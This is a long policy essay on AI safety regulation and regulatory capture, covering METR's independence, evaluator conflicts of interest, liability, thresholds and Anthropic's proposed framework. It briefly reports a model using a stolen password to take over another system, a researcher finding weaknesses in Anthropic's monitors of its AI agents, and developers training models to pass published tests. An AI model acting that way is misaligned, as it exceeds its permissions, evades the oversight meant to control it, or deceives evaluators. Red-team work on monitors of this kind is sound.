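Psychologists and economists have shown that self-interest can easily bias people's judgement without making them dishonest. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement. Some learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the file, and others afterwards. Of the pairs who knew their side first, 28 per cent failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Those who knew their side first had read the same facts as their opponents but sincerely disagreed about what was fair.

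Executives already have a stake in the answer when they read the evidence about AI. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, recommends Amodei's views to policymakers but warns that Amodei's stake in Anthropic "may directly or indirectly alter his analysis". The bias would probably affect the choice of remedy more than the belief in the danger. Of the many possible laws, a founder who is afraid of AI will find it easiest to believe in those his own company could live with. Opponents of regulation have the same difficulty, because their investments make other conclusions comfortable.

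A company can capture regulators even if its motives are sincere. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in 2024, who named several channels of influence besides agenda-setting and direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine the companies' control of information, seven the status that people from AI companies enjoy among officials, and seven the media. An official who admires a company's scientists may adopt their view of the problem without anybody trying to deceive him.

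Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that safety rules for AI are vulnerable to capture, as rules for new technologies often are. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, traces the weakness to how legislatures work. A badly designed rule benefits a few well-organised companies, while the public shares the costs and hardly notices them, and officials who lack technical knowledge turn to the industry for it. He prefers general law, such as liability for harm. Both arguments are about incentives and would hold even if every executive were sincere.

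### Does motive matter?

The merit of an AI rule depends on the harm it prevents and the burdens it imposes, including reduced competition. A company's motives for backing the rule matter only when outsiders cannot assess these effects themselves. If a steel company says that a bridge needs more steel, an engineer can recalculate the load without considering the company's motives, but a town without an engineer has to consider them.

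Discovering that a company has a selfish motive for warning of a danger removes a reason to believe the warning, but it is not evidence that the danger is absent. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and a company then announces that it is. If the company would say so in 90 per cent of cases where the danger was real and 30 per cent where it was not, the official should raise the estimate to about 43 per cent. If the company profits from alarm and would say so in 90 per cent of cases either way, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent.

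Officials depend on the companies for much of their evidence. The case for a speed limit relies on METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company to produce that estimate, which has a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers of the published report have to trust both METR's judgement and Anthropic's reasons for the redactions.

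Drafting calls for the same caution, because small changes in wording can change which companies a rule burdens. In a 2026 post on X, archived by The Code, Amodei said that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would restrain the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". The principles he published in November would cover companies at or near the frontier, and a company that is catching up may well be near it. Amodei may have had a good safety reason for the broader wording, but a legislator who trusted him completely would not think to ask for it.

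Two objections do not depend on whether Amodei is sincere. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Frazier says start-ups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them the cost of compliance, and he would judge a bill by what those companies experience.

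Some statements need less checking because they hurt the company that makes them. Anthropic gained nothing commercially by telling investors that one of its models had used a stolen password to take over someone else's system. That disclosure is better evidence that regulation is needed than anything Amodei has written about his intentions.

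## Which rule designs would reduce the advantage to incumbents?

Legislators can reduce the advantage that a safety rule gives incumbents without determining the companies' motives. The remedy depends on where the advantage comes from. A revenue exemption spares a small firm the cost of an audit but doesn't help a newcomer waiting for approval, and faster approval helps little if an incumbent influences the examiner.

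### Fixed costs

The joint compute and revenue thresholds in the state laws already spare small firms most of the fixed cost. Phasing in the duties as revenue grows would reduce the jump in costs that a firm faces at $500 million. Under the earlier assumptions, paperwork costs $1 million a year, testing one model costs $1 million and a safety team costs $5 million. If all three duties begin at $500 million in revenue, they cost 1.4 per cent of it. If the paperwork begins at $500 million, the tests at $1 billion and the safety team at $2 billion, no step adds more than 0.25 per cent. However, a company with $1.5 billion in revenue could then train a frontier model without a safety team, and officials would have to enforce three thresholds instead of one.

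Governments could also run the tests themselves and recover the money through a levy on revenue. A levy of 0.05 per cent would take $32.5 million a year from Anthropic at its August revenue rate and $250,000 from a company with revenue of $500 million, whereas a flat $1 million test would cost both the same. The government would first have to set up a testing body, and its costs could rise. Crowell & Moring projects more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and testing each of them once at $1 million would cost more than $200 million.

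A yearly review can keep a threshold from covering ordinary firms as computing gets cheaper, but it also gives incumbents a yearly chance to lobby for a lower one. Legislators could require the agency to publish, with each proposed change, a list of the companies it would newly cover and an estimate of what they would pay. They could also apply a lower threshold only to training runs that begin at least a year after the change, so that no start-up becomes subject to the law partway through a run. But a dangerous model might escape the rule during that year.

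### Delay

A deadline for regulatory review limits how much delay can cost a newcomer. An AI law could copy the 1938 drug law and let a developer release its model if the testing body had not objected within a set time, such as 30 days. In the earlier example, a 30-day limit would cap the smaller firm's loss at 8 per cent of its budget, compared with 25 per cent for a 90-day hold. The firm's investors would also know when to expect a decision.

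Officials who run out of time may approve things they would otherwise have questioned. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though the agency disputed their data. If a missed deadline counted as refusal instead, nothing untested would be released, but the regulator's delays would again hurt the newcomer.

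Evaluators can also do much of their work before a model is finished. If a full evaluation takes 60 days and they can do 45 days of it during training, the developer waits 15 days after training ends. Dangerous abilities may appear late in training, so the evaluators would still need to do a final check.

Testing during development suits large companies best. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and internal access at Anthropic. Placing six people at each of ten frontier companies would take 60 people, and METR has told the press it employs about 35. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers even with new money. If evaluators stay scarce,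 the companies that already host them will get quick releases and everyone else will wait. A law could reserve some of the evaluators' time for new applicants, but that would mean less scrutiny of the companies with the most capable models.

### Who controls the tests

An incumbent that influences the test products must pass may not need a costly rule to hold back rivals. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American states adopt as law, voted on whether to approve plastic conduit for wiring. Makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal lost by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to this conduct, but by then the plastic firms had missed years of sales.

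Leading companies could use the same tactic on an AI standards body, especially if they funded it, as Hassabis proposed. Giving seats to smaller developers, open-weight developers and outside researchers would help. However, rivals have their own reasons to prefer a weak test, and the people who understand frontier models best often work for the companies that make them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how American heart specialists handle a similar problem when they write treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor of the firm whose product is under review, may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

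Evaluators who depend on the company they test pose a different problem. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the least demanding evaluator. The best evidence on how to stop this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to one group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

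The Gujarat experimenters changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, so a lottery would keep choosing the same ones, and each change of evaluator would lose months of knowledge about a company's systems. A common fund has fewer drawbacks, provided that the largest contributors do not choose who runs it. American law has a precedent in company accounting. Since 2002, listed companies have funded the body that oversees auditors, each paying roughly in proportion to its market value, while the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the body's board.

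### Is METR independent?

METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports and now works inside the company. If it were gentler with Anthropic than with competitors, Anthropic would in effect face an easier test. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, and other writers have alleged more ties between METR and Anthropic.

Payment is the easiest to check. METR says it is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier companies. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges values these at many millions of dollars. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, but free use for METR's other research is a benefit that Anthropic or OpenAI could withdraw. A common fund could buy the tokens instead.

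Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, claimed in September 2026 that METR ultimately depends on funding from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that his Anthropic shares are all in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR's published list of donors includes neither him nor Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by him, but the list is incomplete.

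Some indirect funding links do hold up. Coefficient Giving, under its earlier name, funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR spun out in 2023. Gyges adds that Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that this programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR but admits having no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026, it makes up about a seventh of the total. METR also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending it to donors. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says that Jaan Tallinn backs that fund and led Anthropic's 2021 funding round.

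Nobody disputes the personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has no post at METR, but Gyges notes that several prominent METR employees once held senior roles at Coefficient Giving. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

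While METR was studying Anthropic before the share sale, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own disclosures. METR used a checklist written by the AI Evaluator Forum, which covers only whether evaluators *simultaneously* work for the company or its direct competitors, so METR could correctly answer no. Many scientific journals ask about the past several years. *PNAS*, for example, counts any competing interest within the previous 48 months.

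METR addresses these concerns with a conflict-of-interest policy that commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test METR gives its staff, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman doubts that METR and its peers pass it. METR's findings are some evidence in its favour. In March 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and published several new weaknesses. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes a similar point about SaferAI, whose main funder is Tallinn. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first among AI companies on safety but has cut the company's score three times.

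None of the documents shows that a donor or a friendship changed a METR finding. METR's reliance on voluntary access is the more serious weakness, because Anthropic could stop letting it in and an evaluator that wants to return has reason to be tactful. Under the October terms, METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, but the November study fell outside those terms. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the company "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. A law could give evaluators a right of access that a company cannot revoke. It could also let a second evaluator read the full text and say whether the redactions hide anything that changes the conclusion.

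Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would reduce the supply of evaluators. METR's founder worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and one of its researchers, Tom Cunningham, came from OpenAI. A four-year ban on evaluating a former employer would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. A shorter ban on taking a job with a company one has just assessed would reduce the supply less, though it might deter researchers who hope to move later. Hashim notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times a typical professor's salary.

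Donations are not obviously safer than fees. Redwood Research, another independent laboratory, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment for their work, as in established industries. Anthropic pays Accenture, which gives the evaluator a steady income but also a reason to please its client. A client can influence an evaluator even when it provides little of the evaluator's revenue. The reported $200 million a year is only about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion, but Enron provided a similarly small part of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's income, and Andersen still approved its accounts, partly because the Houston office depended on Enron.

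A competitor can also have a stake in an evaluator. OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. The Forum's standard would make Goodfire disclose such a stake but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI. A law meant to keep incumbents from using tests against each other, or against newcomers, should treat a rival's investment in an evaluator the same way as the developer's own.

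### Licences, lawsuits and private regulators

Audits leave developers free to release their models but impose a mostly fixed cost, and incumbents can capture them through the choice of auditor. Licensing adds delay and gives officials far more power over newcomers. The risk of capture is greatest when the standards are vague. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and approved customers one at a time. Hashim welcomed the intervention but noted that nobody had defined what made a model safe to release. A company whose chief executive can call the White House will do better under such a system than one that officials there don't know. Published tests, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would narrow the gap, although developers could train their models to pass the published tests.

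Liability, by contrast, grows with the harm. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, or an expected $10 million a year. A developer worth $1 trillion that expects to pay for the damage has reason to spend up to $10 million a year to remove the risk. A start-up worth $50 million can lose only $50 million, so it has reason to spend only up to $50,000 a year.

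Liability therefore favours small firms, but at the expense of their victims, who go uncompensated. Economists call a firm that can't pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance would restore the incentive to take care, but a premium of $10 million would cost the small firm more than all the paperwork, staff and tests assumed earlier. Courts also act slowly, and only after the harm. Judges are hard for one industry to capture because they hear cases of every kind. Incumbents that want protection therefore have to get it from legislators, as a cap on damages or as immunity for companies that pass an audit.

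Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, propose regulating companies instead of their models. The rules might apply to a company based on its total yearly spending on AI research. They think compute thresholds are already failing. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly used too little training compute to count under SB 1047. Compute is also becoming harder to define, because lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, the computing power that produced synthetic training data, and learning that continues after release. Large companies can afford lawyers to argue about such questions.

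A spending threshold clearly exempts small firms and covers what a developer does inside its laboratory as well as what it sells. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect five to ten American companies to meet the threshold. A regulator that deals with so few companies for years may come to depend on them for information and see the technology as they do. The threshold would also exempt an efficient developer that built a dangerous model cheaply.

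Competing private regulators are meant to avoid dependence on a single agency. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to make AI companies meet them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. One regulator might specialise in small developers and design a cheaper process for them. But regulators could also win customers by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could withdraw the licence of a regulator that missed its targets, but it cannot easily measure the risk of a rare catastrophe until one happens.

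In Dean Ball's own 2025 version, developers would join voluntarily and receive protection from some lawsuits over misuse by their customers. This benefit is worth most to the companies with the most customers. If membership were expensive, incumbents would have legal protection that their smaller rivals lacked. Ball has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, after a period as a White House adviser. Hashim worries about experts moving between outside organisations and the laboratories, and Ball's move is a small example.

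### Where the duties should fall

Some opponents of frontier rules would regulate the uses of AI instead of the models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show mathematically that this can make products less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose technology, then a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. Each chooses how much to invest in performance and in safety, and they share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's technology, the specialist's finished product, or both.

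A simplified version leaves out performance. Suppose each point of safety adds $40,000 to revenue, which the two firms split equally. The developer adds x points at a cost of x² thousand dollars, and the specialist then adds y points at a cost of y² thousand. In thousands of dollars, their profits are

developer: 20(x + y) − x²

specialist: 20(x + y) − y²

Without a rule, each firm adds 10 points of safety, because each further point would cost it more than its $20,000 share of the extra revenue.

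| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Finished product must reach 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | $320,000 | $64,000 |
| Developer must reach 12, finished product 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 | $336,000 | $336,000 |

If a rule requires the finished product to reach 16 points when the two firms were already reaching 20, the developer knows that the specialist must get to 16 whatever happens. The developer can then contribute nothing, collect half the revenue and earn $20,000 more than before. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, and find that it happens only when the minimum is no higher than the level the firms would have reached anyway, and not when the rule binds the developer alone. A stronger rule on both firms can raise both profits, because each can invest more without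 the other doing less in response.

In AI, the general developer might be Anthropic or OpenAI, and the specialist a start-up that builds on its model. A weak rule that covers only uses of AI would shift costs from the incumbent to the start-up, which is closer to what critics fear than the effect of most frontier safety laws. Rules should therefore give the general developer its own duties, particularly those that no customer could perform, such as testing the underlying model.

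The model has only one general developer, so it does not cover how a rule would affect competition between Anthropic and a challenger. It also assumes that buyers pay more for safer products. But buyers may pay nothing extra to protect strangers from a biological attack. Firms would then spend little on that protection without a rule, so a weak rule could not make safety much worse. The result therefore applies better to ordinary product safety than to catastrophes.

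### The small developer with a dangerous model

A small developer may one day build a dangerous model, so every exemption for small firms leaves a gap, as California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53. Legislators can close most of this gap by exempting small firms only from duties that mainly produce documents, while keeping the duties that protect the public directly. A start-up could be exempt from frameworks, audits and half-yearly reports but still have to submit a sufficiently capable model to a government test for one or two of the worst harms.

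Suppose a test costs the government $1 million per model and catches half of the dangerous ones, and each dangerous model released does $10 billion of damage. The test pays for itself if more than about one model in 5,000 is dangerous. Nobody knows the real rate. If it were one in 100,000, which might be closer to the truth for models well behind the frontier, the government would be wasting most of its money. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that testing too broadly diverts scarce experts from the riskiest systems. Testing should therefore start at a level of capability that officials have some reason to fear, and they could raise that threshold as they learned more.

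With free testing, regulation harms competition only when a model fails or a release has to wait. A start-up would still face delay, though a short deadline would limit it, and an open-weight developer might fail a test that a closed one could pass. A government that refuses to accept any harm to competition cannot cover small developers of dangerous models at all.

### Anthropic's framework, clause by clause

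Anthropic's June 2026 framework touches on most of these design choices. Amodei's November principles are stricter in places, but the framework gives more of the details that determine who pays.

The weakest part of its scope clause is the suggestion that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. Legislators could accept such a threshold for the free government test while keeping the financial thresholds for everything else.

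In its yearly review of the thresholds, the agency would take advice from "industry", which could mean only the incumbents. The clause should name smaller and open-weight developers as groups to consult, and it should require the list described above of newly covered companies.

The framework has a single tier, so every company above the threshold must produce a safety framework, system cards, a yearly certificate of compliance and a risk report every six months. Firms just over the threshold could file the risk report yearly instead. The security clause calls for protection in proportion to the damage a theft would do, so the requirement is no lighter for smaller firms. The framework does support trials in which the government tests a company's defences by attacking them. Offering these tests free to the smallest covered firms would help with security costs, which are barely lower for firms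 with less revenue.

The evaluation clause needs the most work. It would require each covered developer to engage a qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. Anthropic already works with METR and is talking to Hugging Face. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture. A newcomer might find every evaluator busy. Under the enforcement clause, the agency could treat a missing evaluation as a violation, and its remedies could include barring the developer from releasing further models. A shortage of evaluators could therefore block a newcomer that had done nothing dangerous. The law should excuse a developer that applied in time but could not find an evaluator, and have the government carry out the evaluation instead.

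Anthropic mentions pooled funding, random assignment and a waiting period before evaluators may join a developer, but only as options for governments. Pooled funding and the waiting period should be compulsory from the start, and random assignment could wait until there are more evaluators to choose from. The clause also requires an evaluator to have no "financial interest in the developer", but does not specify whether a consulting firm that earns $200 million a year from Anthropic has one.

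The framework would delay rivals less than Amodei's later proposals because it has no general waiting period before release. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. If it had to go to court, any emergency order would lapse after a set period unless a judge upheld it. The framework would also hold models of equal ability to the same standard, whoever made them, which would protect newcomers from a regulator that favors established companies. Without a waiting period, however, a developer could release a dangerous model before anyone had the power to stop it, and no later order could undo the release of an open-weight model.

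Fines would rise with worldwide revenue, so they would not fall hardest on the smallest covered firms. Complying with the law would not protect companies from lawsuits, so they would still face the one cost that grows with the harm they do. Start-ups below the thresholds would face that cost too, but only up to what they were worth.
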